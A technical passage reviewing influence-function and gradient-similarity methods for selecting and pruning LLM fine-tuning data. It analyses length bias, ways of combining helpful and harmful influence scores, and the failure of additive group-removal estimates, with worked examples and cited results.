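DeGMatch and LESS average a solution's loss over its tokens, while the fine-tuning loss *L*(*d*, θ) sums it. For a solution with *T* tokens, the summed gradient points in the same direction as the averaged one but is *T* times as long. Summing therefore leaves a cosine unchanged but multiplies a dot product or an influence score by *T*.

In the model with a shared part and independent noise, suppose each token's gradient has noise of length 1 and a shared part of length 0.01. As a solution grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens, its averaged gradient shrinks from 0.10 to 0.014, while its summed gradient grows from 10 to 141. Averaging therefore tends to favor short examples, and summing gives long ones more extreme scores.

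On short instruction data, the dot product favors short answers, as expected. When Xia and colleagues used dot products of averaged gradients, the selected answers averaged 11 to 20 tokens, depending on the task, compared with 105 for random selection. On BBH, switching to cosine similarity raised the average length from 19 to 101 tokens and accuracy from 37.4% to 41.5%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes the same problem in a gradient-based safety score. Without normalization, the answers in the 1,000 highest-scoring examples averaged only 12 tokens.

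For long reasoning, the bias can reverse even with averaging. The 10,000 longest solutions in Lee and colleagues' pool had an averaged gradient of length 42.3, compared with 31.2 for the whole pool. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports larger gradients and more concentrated update directions for long reasoning solutions than for short ones, especially in larger models. One likely reason is that long solutions are harder for the model to predict. The longest solutions in the DeGMatch pool had a median loss per token of 1.77, compared with 1.14 for the whole pool, and tokens that a model predicts badly tend to have large gradients.

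Averaging influence over tokens instead of summing it can change which solution pruning removes. Suppose a 2,000-token solution has a harmful influence of −2 per token and a 12,000-token solution has −1 per token. Averaging ranks the short solution as worse, but the sums are −4,000 and −12,000, so summing ranks the long one as worse. A score meant to estimate the effect of removing a solution should use the same weighting as the training code, which may weight all solutions equally or all tokens equally. Weighting tokens equally makes long solutions count for more.

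Scaling every gradient to the same length avoids the choice. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in their tests of K-FAC to prevent a few very large gradients from dominating the scores. But scaling doesn't remove directions that the gradients share.

### A similar bias in likelihood scores

Selection by likelihood has a related problem with the length of reasoning steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had four models each write five solutions to each of LIMO's 800 problems, then used several existing rules to choose five of the 20 solutions per problem. One rule chose the solutions with the highest average log-probability per token under Qwen3-4B-Base, on the theory that the model learns best from text to which it already assigns high probability.

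All the rules favored solutions with more tokens per step. The first token of a step, such as "Wait" or "But", usually has a low probability because the reasoning could continue in many ways. In a longer step, this token has less effect on the average log-probability. If the first token has a log-probability of −6 and every other token −0.3, the average is −0.87 for a step of 10 tokens and −0.40 for a step of 60. The longer step looks more natural even though the model predicts the rest of both steps equally well.

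Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One drops the first token of each step from the average, and the other uses regression to remove the effect of the proportion of first tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 solutions chosen in different ways and tested it on MATH500.

| Selection rule | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 59.4% |
| Random | 73.2% |
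| Longest solutions | 77.8% |
| Leaving out first tokens | 77.8% |
| Regression on the share of first tokens | 80.0% |

The uncorrected rule did much worse than chance, but step length may not be the only reason. The rule also drew too heavily on a single source model, while the corrected rules mixed the sources more evenly.

The same bias could affect the Mid-PPL baseline in the LIMO pruning experiment, because perplexity depends on the average log-probability. Solutions with unusually short or long steps could fall outside the middle range regardless of their quality. Influence scores use gradients rather than likelihoods, but low-probability tokens also tend to have large gradients. The words that open each step could therefore explain part of the similarity between the gradients of long solutions, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

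### Whether EK-FAC scores have the same problem

Lee and colleagues studied gradient similarity, not influence functions with a Hessian. The inverse Hessian might reduce the problem by shrinking the gradient's components in high-curvature directions, where gradients often vary most. TAROT makes a related correction by rescaling its gradient features to vary equally in all directions, which may be why its selections for different targets overlapped so little.

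However, EK-FAC may not shrink the right directions. It measures curvature using tokens sampled from the model, whose gradients average to zero. So even if the written solutions all push the model in the same direction, that direction need not have high curvature. Heavy damping would weaken any correction further.

Humane and colleagues computed their scores after ten epochs of fine-tuning, which could help because the training gradients average to zero at a minimum of the training loss, leaving no shared mean. But this may not be enough, because the correlation Lee and colleagues reported was still 0.87 after they removed only the mean.

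The clearest check would be to repeat the matched replacement with EK-FAC. One could score the LIMO solutions against *C* and *I*, score them again against answers of the same lengths and likelihoods to unrelated questions, and compare the two lists of 80 solutions to remove. One could also compute a list from each half of the original targets, and their overlap would show how much agreement to expect when the ranking does depend on the target. *C* and *I* would need separate replacements because wrong answers may be longer than correct ones, in which case the contrast between the two sets could itself favor solutions of a certain length.

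A second measurement would show how much of the shared directions the Hessian removes. Multiplying every gradient by (*G* + λ*I*)^(−1/2) turns the influence score into an ordinary dot product, apart from its sign. Lee and colleagues measured the energy in the mean and the 50 strongest directions for raw gradients, and one could do the same for these transformed gradients at several values of λ.

Neither measurement would test whether the shared directions make pruning worse. Testing that would require retraining with several seeds on three versions of the dataset: one without the 80 solutions chosen by the real ranking, one without 80 chosen by the replacement ranking, and one without 80 chosen at random with matching lengths. If the replacement ranking worked as well as the real one, the choice of target answers would add nothing to the method.

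## Combining helpful and harmful influence by sign and square

Scoring LIMO against *C* and *I* gives each training solution one influence score per target question, but pruning needs a single ranking. Humane and colleagues begin by averaging an example's scores within each set:

$$s_C(d)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v\in C}\mathcal{I}(d;v),\qquad s_I(d)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{v\in I}\mathcal{I}(d;v).$$

Here 𝓘(*d*; *v*) is the influence of training example *d* on the model's completion for question *v*. A good training example has a high *s*_C and a low *s*_I.

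### What an average hides

The influence formula is linear in the gradient of the target quantity, so the average *s*_C(*d*) is the estimated effect of *d* on the mean log-likelihood of the correct completions. But this mean can rise while most of the completions become less likely. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) describes two ways in which averaging misleads: dominance, where a few large scores outweigh all the others, and compensation, where opposite effects cancel.

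The table shows both with made-up scores for four training examples on four questions in *C*. For the average rank, the lowest score on each question gets rank 1 and the highest gets rank 4.

| Training example | Scores on the four questions | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| X | 8, −1, −1, −1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Z | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 2.25 |

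X has the highest average score, although it makes three of the four correct completions less likely. Its gain on the first question, however large, can add at most one correct answer. Y and Z have the same average, although Y has no effect and Z has a large effect on every question.

A few questions could dominate the combined score because the formula does not put questions on a common scale. If one completion's gradient is ten times as long as another's, its scores will tend to be about ten times as large. A long wrong completion could then count for more than several short ones.

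### Average ranks

To limit dominance, Humane and colleagues also rank the training examples separately for each question and average the ranks:

$$r_C(d)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v\in C}\mathrm{rank}\big(\mathcal{I}(d;v)\big),$$

with *r*_I defined in the same way. Every question now has equal weight, and W comes out ahead of X in the table. The disadvantage is that ranks ignore the size of an effect. The LIMO scores have long tails, with many examples near zero on the correct set, and a tiny difference between two such examples can put them many places apart. This is a good reason to use ranks alongside scores rather than instead of them, as Humane and colleagues do.

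Humane and colleagues describe the ranks ambiguously. They sort the examples "in descending order", which would normally give rank 1 to the highest score. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on a different attribution method, states this convention explicitly. But Humane and colleagues then remove examples with a low *s*_C and a low *r*_C. If rank 1 is the highest score, these conditions conflict. They would select for removal an example with scores of −8, 1, 1 and 1, whose average is low because of one question but which ranks well on the other three, even though ranks are supposed to prevent such removals.

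The conditions work only if ranks rise with scores, as in the table. If rank 1 is the highest score instead, both conditions must be reversed, so that the examples removed are those with *high* average ranks on *C* and *low* average ranks on *I*.

### The Correct, Incorrect and Combined cuts

For light pruning, Humane and colleagues remove only examples that meet a score threshold and a rank threshold together.

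| Cut | Condition for removal | Share of LIMO removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Low *s*_C and low *r*_C | 20% |
| Incorrect | High *s*_I and high *r*_I | 10% |
| Combined | Both of the conditions above | 10% |

Requiring examples to meet both thresholds for removal spares those that look bad because of a single question. It also makes the thresholds harder to reproduce. The lowest 20% of examples by score and the lowest 20% by rank will overlap only partly, so removing 20% of the dataset requires looser thresholds. If scores and ranks were unrelated, each threshold would have to include about 45% of the examples. Many pairs of thresholds remove the same number of examples but different ones, and Humane and colleagues do not report which pair they used.

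The numbers for the Combined cut do not match its description. Out of 800 examples, the Correct cut removes 160 and the Incorrect cut removes 80. For 80 examples to meet both conditions, every example in the Incorrect cut would also have to be in the Correct cut. The Combined and Incorrect cuts would then remove the same examples, so testing both would be pointless. If the Correct and Incorrect cuts were unrelated, they would share only about 16 examples. Humane and colleagues probably loosened the thresholds for the Combined cut until 10% of the examples qualified.

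They also plot the training examples with *s*_C on the horizontal axis and *s*_I on the vertical axis. Most outliers are in the top left, which means they make correct completions less likely and wrong ones more likely. This is some evidence that the two sets measure different things. If the scores mostly reflected features that all long solutions share, they would usually rise and fall together, and the outliers would lie toward the bottom left and top right.

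These outliers are the worst examples only if the scores have the sign the cuts assume, and the printed influence formula has the opposite sign. Reversing the sign of both scores moves a point from the top left to the bottom right, which would make the same outliers the most valuable examples in the dataset.

### The sign-and-square rule

For the 50% cut, Humane and colleagues replace the thresholds with one formula:

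$$A(d)=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(s_C)\,s_C^2}{\sigma_C}-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(s_I)\,s_I^2}{\sigma_I}.$$

They rank the examples by the score *A*(*d*), which is different from the accuracy *A*(*D*), and keep the top half. Squaring removes the sign, so the formula puts it back. The paper does not define σ_C and σ_I, but the usual reading is that they are the standard deviations of *s*_C and *s*_I across the training examples. It also gives no reason for squaring and does not compare the rule with plain subtraction, *s*_C − *s*_I. The calculations below use invented scores to show how the two rules differ.

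Squaring preserves the order of examples on either score alone. For instance, scores of −3, −0.5, 1 and 2 become −9, −0.25, 1 and 4. If every example had the same *s*_I, the rule would rank them by *s*_C. But squaring changes how much harm a given amount of help can offset. The next table sets both σ's to 1.

| *s*_C | *s*_I | Plain subtraction | Sign-and-square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
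| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| −0.5 | −3 | 2.5 | −0.25 + 9 = 8.75 |

The rules rank the first two examples differently. The example at (3, 2) makes correct completions much more likely but also makes wrong ones more likely. The example at (1, −1) has smaller effects, but both are desirable. Subtraction ranks (1, −1) higher, while squaring ranks (3, 2) higher.

Both rules rank (−0.5, −3) first, although it makes correct completions slightly less likely. Its high score comes entirely from discouraging wrong completions. This may not help much, because a model that becomes less likely to write one wrong solution may write another instead. Squaring makes this worse by giving so much weight to a single large score.

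This happens because a small increase in *s*_C raises *A* at a rate of 2|*s*_C|/σ_C, so extra help counts six times as much for an example with *s*_C = 3 as for one with *s*_C = 0.5. Under subtraction, extra help counts the same for every example. As a result, squaring favors examples with one extreme average over examples with two moderate ones.

Squaring may be justified if small averages are mostly noise, because it gives them little weight. But a large average can also come from one dominant question, and squaring then adds to the distortion. In the table of four training examples, squaring increases X's lead over W from 0.25 to 0.56. Humane and colleagues use ranks in the lighter cuts to prevent this kind of distortion, but the formula for the 50% cut contains no ranks.

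### When squaring changes the 50% cut

The two rules can order examples very differently but may still remove nearly the same half of the dataset. When the σ's are equal, *A*(*d*) is positive exactly when *s*_C is greater than *s*_I, because signed squaring preserves order. The subtraction score is positive in the same cases, so the rules can disagree about the order of two examples only if both have scores on the same side of zero.

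If *s*_C is greater than *s*_I for exactly 400 of the 800 examples, both rules keep those 400 and remove the rest. If it is greater for 480, both rules remove the other 320 and can disagree only about which 80 of the 480 to remove. Squaring could matter more in a 10% cut, where the scores near the cutoff could all be well below zero.

This agreement depends on the two σ's being equal. If they differ, the sign of *A*(*d*) depends on whether *s*_C/√σ_C is greater than *s*_I/√σ_I, which can result in selecting a very different half of the data.

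### Dependence on scale

Dividing by σ seems intended to put the two averages on the same scale, but after squaring it does only part of the job. Suppose every *s*_I becomes ten times as large, perhaps because the wrong completions are longer. Then σ_I also rises from 1 to 10. The example at (3, 2) moves to (3, 20), and its score becomes

$$9-\frac{400}{10}=-31.$$

The example at (1, −1) moves to (1, −10), and its score becomes 1 + 100/10 = 11. The original scores were 5 and 2, so changing the units alone reversed the order. Dividing by σ² instead would have kept the scores at 5 and 2. If Humane and colleagues used σ to mean the variance, their rule already does this, but that would be unusual notation.

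With σ as the standard deviation, each term can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(s)\,s^2}{\sigma}=\sigma\,\operatorname{sign}(s)\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

The rule thus standardizes each average, squares it, and multiplies by σ, which gives more weight to whichever set has the wider spread. A wide spread can indicate unreliable scores. If the spread were all noise, averages over 25 questions in *I* would vary twice as much as averages over 100 in *C*, and the rule would count harm twice as heavily as help because harm was measured less precisely.

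### Dependence on the zero point

The ranking also depends on where zero lies, because the rule squares each score's distance from zero. Adding 10 to every *s*_C changes neither which examples help more than others nor the standard deviation. But the three examples move to (13, 2), (11, −1) and (9.5, −3), with combined scores of 165, 122 and 99.25, so the example that ranked first now ranks last. Ranking by subtraction keeps its original order, because every difference shifts by the same amount.

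After such a shift, nearly every *s*_C is positive and its sign carries no information. Small differences in *s*_C also count for far more than similar differences in *s*_I, because squaring magnifies changes in large numbers.

If training on almost any LIMO solution makes long mathematical text more likely, the gradient directions that long solutions share could cause a shift. The shift should vanish at a minimum of the training loss, where the training gradients average to zero, but it can remain if fine-tuning stops earlier. Subtracting the training-set average from each of *s*_C and *s*_I before squaring would remove it.

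### Voting on the worst examples

Vitel and Chhabra tested two alternatives to averaging. One sums the ranks that an example receives across questions and layers of the model. The other is positional voting, in which each question casts *k* votes against the lowest-scoring training example, *k* − 1 against the next lowest, and so on down to zero. For questions alone, the number of votes against *d* is

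$$V_k(d)=\sum_v \max\big(k-b_v(d),\,0\big),$$

where *b*ᵥ(*d*) is the number of training examples that score lower than *d* on question *v*. The examples with the most votes are the ones to remove.

With *k* = 2, the earlier table of four examples gives 1 vote against W, 4 against X, 3 against Y and 4 against Z. Voting separates Y from Z, which neither averages nor average ranks can do. It can separate them because high scores on some questions don't offset low scores on others.

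Vitel and Chhabra tested these rules on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took up to 4,500 training examples per task, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned four models ranging from 355 million to 7 billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, retrained, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

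On Mistral 7B, voting usually gave higher accuracy than averaging when the scores came from TracIn or from DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian. It usually gave lower accuracy than averaging when the scores were cosine similarities. With voting, DataInf scores from the first eight layers won 84% of their head-to-head comparisons with other ways of choosing examples.

The results for Llama-3.2 1B were much worse. Removing examples at random won 64% of its comparisons, while the best results were 65% for summed ranks, 63% for averaging and 58% for voting. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, random removal led to 80.2% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for summed ranks of DataInf scores from layers 4 to 7. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the same ranks did better, with 76.9% accuracy compared with 73.3% for random removal. Many of the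 mislabeled examples had scores at the helpful end of the range, and a better way of combining scores cannot help much when the scores are wrong on most questions.

The choice of *k* also matters. Vitel and Chhabra normally set it to the number of examples they planned to remove, or 1,350 from a training set of 4,500. But in a separate test on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, voting on TracIn and DataInf scores found the most mislabeled examples when *k* was between 10 and 50. Cosine scores worked best with a larger *k*.

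It is hard to tell how much of the improvement on Mistral came from voting itself. The rank and voting rules ignore validation questions that the model answered incorrectly, while the average includes them. The rules also combine scores across both layers and questions, so some of the gain may come from handling disagreements between layers. A flipped label is also a much clearer defect than anything likely to be wrong with a LIMO solution.

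For pruning LIMO, each question in *C* could count as one vote against the examples with the lowest scores, and each question in *I* as one vote against those with the highest. Dividing each set's votes by its number of questions would give help and harm equal weight without using either σ.

### One strong effect or many weak ones

Rules designed for selection often score an example by its best result, which is the opposite of voting. *STRIDE* scores each training example by its best rank on any question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares a similar rule with averaging log₂(1/*r*), where *r* is a document's rank from the top. The logarithm gives the top ranks most of the weight, because falling from first to second lowers the average as much as falling from 400th to 800th. In practice, the paper uses the best rank.

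A best-rank rule makes sense for finding a few useful examples in a large pool, but it can work poorly for pruning. In the table of four examples, W, X and Z each rank first on at least one question, so the rule would remove Y before any of them. Y is the only example that doesn't help on any question, but it does no harm, while X and Z each make several correct completions less likely.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) instead calculates a signed change for each token in an example and applies a function to these changes before averaging them. One of its functions replaces negative changes with zero, so harm to some tokens cannot cancel a benefit to others. Pruning would need the reverse, keeping only the negative scores on correct completions. Applied to questions, this would give W and Y a score of 0, X a score of −0.75 and Z a score of −1.5. The sign-and-square rule cannot separate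 Y from Z this way because it squares the averages, after the opposite effects have canceled.

### BIDS and normalizing each question

The selection method BIDS deals with dominance by putting all the questions on the same scale. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* after finding that LESS scores were much larger for some tasks than for others. They used LESS to choose data for Llama-3-8B from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems, with an equal number of target questions from each of seven benchmarks.

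When LESS selected 10% of the pool, 9,304 of the roughly 28,900 chosen examples had their highest average influence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only 280 had it on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Yet compared with random selection, LESS did slightly worse on MMLU (64.7% against 64.9%) and better on IFEval (19.3% against 17.8%). High influence scores on a task therefore did not mean that the model had more to gain on that task.

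The length of the target answers may explain part of the difference in scale. MMLU has the shortest answers and the highest average influence, and across six of the seven tasks the correlation between answer length and influence was −0.77. Gradient magnitude cannot be the direct cause, because LESS compares gradients by their cosine. Within individual tasks, however, Dai, Zhang and colleagues found no clear tendency for shorter answers to have higher scores.

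BIDS has two steps. It first standardizes the scores for each target question *j*,

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\mathcal{I}(d_i;v_j)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that question's scores across all the training examples. It then builds the subset one example at a time. For each candidate, it finds the question on which the candidate most exceeds the average of the examples chosen so far, and it adds the candidate with the largest excess. For example, suppose the chosen examples average 1.5 on one question and 0.2 on another. A candidate that scores 2.0 on the first question exceeds the average by 0.5, while a candidate that scores 1.0 on the second exceeds it by 0.8. BIDS would choose the second candidate, because the subset has less to offer on that question.

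The results below are for 10% subsets. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K, and the last column averages all seven benchmarks. The task-by-task scores for the simpler rules come from the first version of the BIDS paper.

| Selection rule | GSM-Plus | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.9% | 24.0% | 44.9% |
| Sum of all scores | 43.8% | 23.7% | 44.6% |
| Highest task average (LESS) | 44.6% | 24.3% | 44.4% |
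| Highest score on any question | 44.1% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest standardized score on any question | 45.4% | 25.2% | 45.6% |
| BIDS | 45.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% |

Summing the scores gives the same ranking as averaging them, so the second row is the closest to how Humane and colleagues compute *s*_C. Summing did worse than random selection here, and in five of six comparisons across two models and three subset sizes. Standardizing the scores improved both math results. Choosing examples one at a time raised the overall average further but did not help with math. These differences are small. If the MATH score comes from all 5,000 test questions, its standard error is about 0.6 points, so a one-point lead could partly be luck.

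For pruning, the standardization is more useful than the one-at-a-time selection. It gives each question's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in scale and any common shift. One could then average the standardized scores over *C* and over *I* and take the difference. This would not prevent opposite effects from canceling, and it would amplify questions whose scores are almost entirely noise. The selection step is less suitable because it favors an example for its effect on a single question, regardless of its effect on the others. BIDS also has no counterpart to *I*, since all its targets are answers the model should learn to give.

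Dai, Zhang and colleagues report that training for four epochs on a 15% subset chosen by BIDS gave a higher average score than four epochs on the full dataset, 47.1% against 46.7%. The lead came mainly from IFEval and BBH. Training on the full dataset gave better results in mathematics, with 51.5% against 47.0% on GSM-Plus and 32.3% against 26.9% on MATH.

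## Removing many examples at once

Once every example has a combined score, pruning removes the bottom of the ranking in one step, as Humane and colleagues did when they cut 10 or 20% of LIMO. But an influence score estimates the effect of removing one example while all the others stay. Using the scores to remove 80 examples assumes that the 80 effects add up:

$$f(\theta_{D\setminus S})-f(\theta^*)\approx-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\in S}\mathcal{I}_f(d).$$

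The predicted effects of removing examples add up because the derivation of the score treats both the shift in the parameters and the change in *f* as linear. If the actual effects also added up, the best *k* examples to remove would be the *k* with the worst scores, but otherwise the best group can be quite different.

### Four training points

The one-parameter model from earlier shows how the sum can fail. Suppose the training points are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the loss on each point is half its squared distance from θ. The best parameter is the mean, θ = 2. The target is 3, so its loss is 0.5, and removing the right examples should lower that loss.

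The gradient of the loss on a zero is 2, so the formula predicts that removing one zero moves θ up by 0.5 and lowers the target's loss by 0.5. θ actually moves to 2.67, the mean of the other three points, and the loss falls by 0.44, which is close to the estimate.

The sum predicts that removing both zeros will lower the loss by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative. Removing them actually moves θ from 2 to 4, which is as far above the target as 2 was below it, so the loss stays at 0.5.

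The prediction is wrong in two ways. It counts every increase in θ as equally useful, although the benefit shrinks as θ approaches 3 and further increases do harm. It also gives a total shift of 1, when the actual shift is 2. Removing exactly one zero would be best here, but no ranking can express that, because the two zeros are identical and any scoring method gives them the same score.

The error in the predicted shift grows as more points are removed. In this model, removing *k* of *n* points moves θ by *n*/(*n* − *k*) times the predicted amount, which is about 1.11 times for 80 of 800 points and 2 times for 400 of 800. The error can be larger in a model with many parameters, because a few examples may be the only ones that determine some direction in parameter space.

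### Groups that behave almost additively

Adding up the influences of individual examples can still be accurate enough to rank groups by their effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training points from each. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most were chosen so that their points had something in common, for instance similar features or a strong influence on the same test point. After retraining without each group, they found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, although the predictions were often far too small.

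This agreement is encouraging, but some of it probably reflects group size. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest and would usually have larger effects, whereas pruning involves choosing among groups of the same size. The tendency to underestimate also did not hold for groups whose removal was predicted to *lower* the test loss, which are the groups pruning is meant to remove. In the four-point example, the sum overestimates the gain from removing such a group.

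Koh and colleagues also proved that the correlation need not hold in general, and they left neural networks as an open question. Their analysis relies on a better estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, which uses only the curvature of the data that remain:

$$\Delta\theta=\Big(\sum_{d\notin S}\nabla^2L(d)+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{d\in S}\nabla L(d).$$

For the two zeros with λ = 0, the gradients add up to 4 and the remaining curvature is 2, so the estimated shift is 4/2 = 2, which is correct. The estimate is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. However, each candidate group needs its own inverse matrix, while the influence formula uses the same one for all groups.

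### Examples that hide each other's effects

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the group of at most *k* examples whose removal changes a target most. They proved that ranking examples by influence can fail even in linear regression with *k* = 1. The influence formula ignores an example's leverage *h*, which measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for it. The actual effect of removing the example is 1/(1 − *h*) times the estimate, so removing an outlier with *h* = 0.5 has twice the estimated effect.

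Correcting each score for leverage does not solve the problem for groups. If a dataset contains *c* identical copies of an example, removing them all has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one, which is always more than *c* times. Each of the four points has a leverage of ¼, so removing both zeros moves θ three times as far as removing one. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They call the opposite case cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

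In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found such failures in realistic regression data. In one simulation, 1,000 points follow a downward trend, but 10 distant points pull the fitted slope up to +0.52. Without those 10, the slope is −0.99. Methods that add up the effects of removing individual points chose a mix of distant and ordinary points to remove, and the slope stayed positive. Each distant point looks unimportant because the other nine keep the slope positive when it is removed, a problem known as masking.

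The same thing happened in a gene-expression dataset with 65,539 points. A greedy method that removed one point at a time and refitted the line after each removal reversed the sign of the slope by removing 172 points. The additive methods failed to reverse it even when they could remove 656.

Masking could cause a ranked cut to keep harmful math solutions or remove useful ones. If ten solutions share a faulty habit, removing one leaves nine that still reinforce it, so each can have a score near zero and the cut may keep all ten. Solutions that share a useful technique can each seem unnecessary for the same reason, and the cut may remove them all.

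*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyzes the second case with eight training points in four clusters. Each cluster supports its own test points as long as at least one member remains. Removing a single point changes nothing unless it is alone in its cluster, so seven of the eight points have a leave-one-out value of zero. Pruning by these values can remove an entire cluster, and accuracy drops suddenly when the last member is removed. Influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining, so they have the same weakness.

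*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions are often imprecise, and tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The paper proposes a rescaled score that improves accuracy with little extra computation. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800 solutions has far more parameters than examples, although long solutions contain many tokens and so constrain the model more than 800 single labels would.

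### An interaction term

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects one of the two errors in the four-point example by accounting for the curvature of the target. Let *u*_d = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*), let *u*_S be the sum of these vectors over the group, and let *H*_f be the Hessian of the target loss *f*. The estimated change from removing *S* becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

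The first term is the usual sum, and the second expands into one contribution *u*_aᵀ*H*_f*u*_b for each pair of examples. Where the target loss curves upward, this contribution is positive if removing the two examples would move the model in similar directions and negative if it would move the model in opposite directions.

For the two zeros, the first term is −1.0 and the second is +0.5, so the predicted change is −0.5. This estimate no longer implies a negative loss, but the actual change is zero. The error remains because the method keeps the straight-line estimate of the parameter shift, which places θ at 3 instead of 4.

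The researchers tested the correction on six combinations of small models and datasets by removing groups of similar training examples, usually 400 at a time, and retraining from scratch. In all six cases, the corrected estimates ranked the groups' effects more accurately than summed influence did, and the correlation rose by as much as 0.67.

The method can also select data. Adding examples instead of removing them reverses the sign of the first term but not the second. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty set *S* and repeatedly adds the example with the lowest value of

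$$m(d\mid S)=-\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_d+\frac{1}{n^2}u_S^\top H_f\,u_d+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_d^\top H_f\,u_d.$$

The first term favors examples that lower the target loss. The second penalizes examples whose effects overlap with those already chosen, and the third penalizes examples with large effects of their own. The algorithm computes the vectors once and only updates *u*_S after each choice, so it needs no retraining between choices. In the main experiment, this greedy step took about 50 seconds per target task.

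### When summed influence did worse than chance

In that experiment, each method selected 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a random 5% of the pool and used that model to compute the scores. They then fine-tuned the original model on each method's selection. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds for the two math tasks. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems. NV-Embed matches texts with a separate embedding model.

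| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | 19.4 ± 1.1% | 20.6 ± 1.0% |
| LESS | 41.8 ± 1.3% | 8.8 ± 2.9% |
| Random | 46.8 ± 2.7% | 24.7 ± 0.7% |
| Influence with the interaction term | 52.7 ± 1.0% | 30.9 ± 0.7% |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 ± 0.5% | 8.4 ± 1.1% |
| RDS+ | 58.4 ± 1.3% | 24.7 ± 2.9% |

On GSM8K, summed influence did 27 points worse than random selection, far more than variation between seeds can explain. The AQuA results are harder to interpret. Guessing among its five options would give about 20%, so scores below 9% suggest a systematic problem with how those models answer.

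The paper attributes the collapse to redundancy among the highest-scoring examples, which resemble one another and so together teach the model much less than the sum of their scores implies. The direct evidence comes from small image classifiers. Selecting a few hundred images by summed influence drew most of them from a few classes, while the corrected method covered the classes as evenly as random selection did. The researchers did not measure redundancy in the Llama subsets.

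Other results in the table complicate this explanation. LESS also scores examples one at a time and has no penalty for overlap, yet it scored more than twice as high as summed influence on GSM8K. LESS compares gradients by their cosine, which ignores their size, so examples with unusually large gradients may be part of the problem for summed influence. The corrected method penalizes both overlap and an example's own large effect, so the comparison does not show how much each penalty contributes.

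RDS+ did best on GSM8K, although it does not estimate interactions either. The researchers suggest that GSM8K problems are so uniform that finding nearly identical training examples works well. If so, similarity among the chosen examples is not always harmful.

### Why a 10% cut is different

This experiment does not show that removing the worst 10% of a dataset fails. Keeping only 5% of a pool can fill the training set with one kind of example, but a 10% cut of LIMO leaves 720 of its 800 solutions. Even if the 80 removed solutions were all alike, the other 720 would be as varied as before. The Llama result also depends on which examples rank highest, whereas a mild cut depends on which rank lowest.

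Some evidence supports mild cuts. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports an experiment on a reward model, which learns to score answers by human preference. Removing the 10% of training examples that influence functions ranked most harmful, then retraining from the original checkpoint, gave higher accuracy than the other pruning methods at the same cut size. Gradient similarity found harmful examples about as well as chance. But preference labels can be plainly wrong, so harmful examples may be easier to find in preference data than among curated math solutions.

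Pruning is riskier when it removes more of the data. Brajovic and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, using data Banzhaf values, which average an example's effect over many random subsets of the training data. This worked better than random removal until about half the data was gone. After that, pruning with values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random removal, while pruning with values estimated from 1,000 models still did slightly better. Since the more precise estimates did worse, noise in the scores is unlikely to be the main problem.

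They also found that the best set to keep depends on how much of the data is kept. Sets chosen to retain 5, 10 or 15% of the data each gave their highest accuracy at exactly that size, and accuracy collapsed when slightly more or less was removed. For LIMO, a solution that is unnecessary when 720 others remain may be essential when only 400 do, so a good 50% cut may not be a good 10% cut extended further down the same ranking.

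Their remedy is to choose the whole retained set at once. If *v*ⱼ is the total influence of the retained examples on test question *j*, their method maximizes

$$\alpha\sum_j v_j-(1-\alpha)\sum_j\max(v_j-\kappa,\,0).$$

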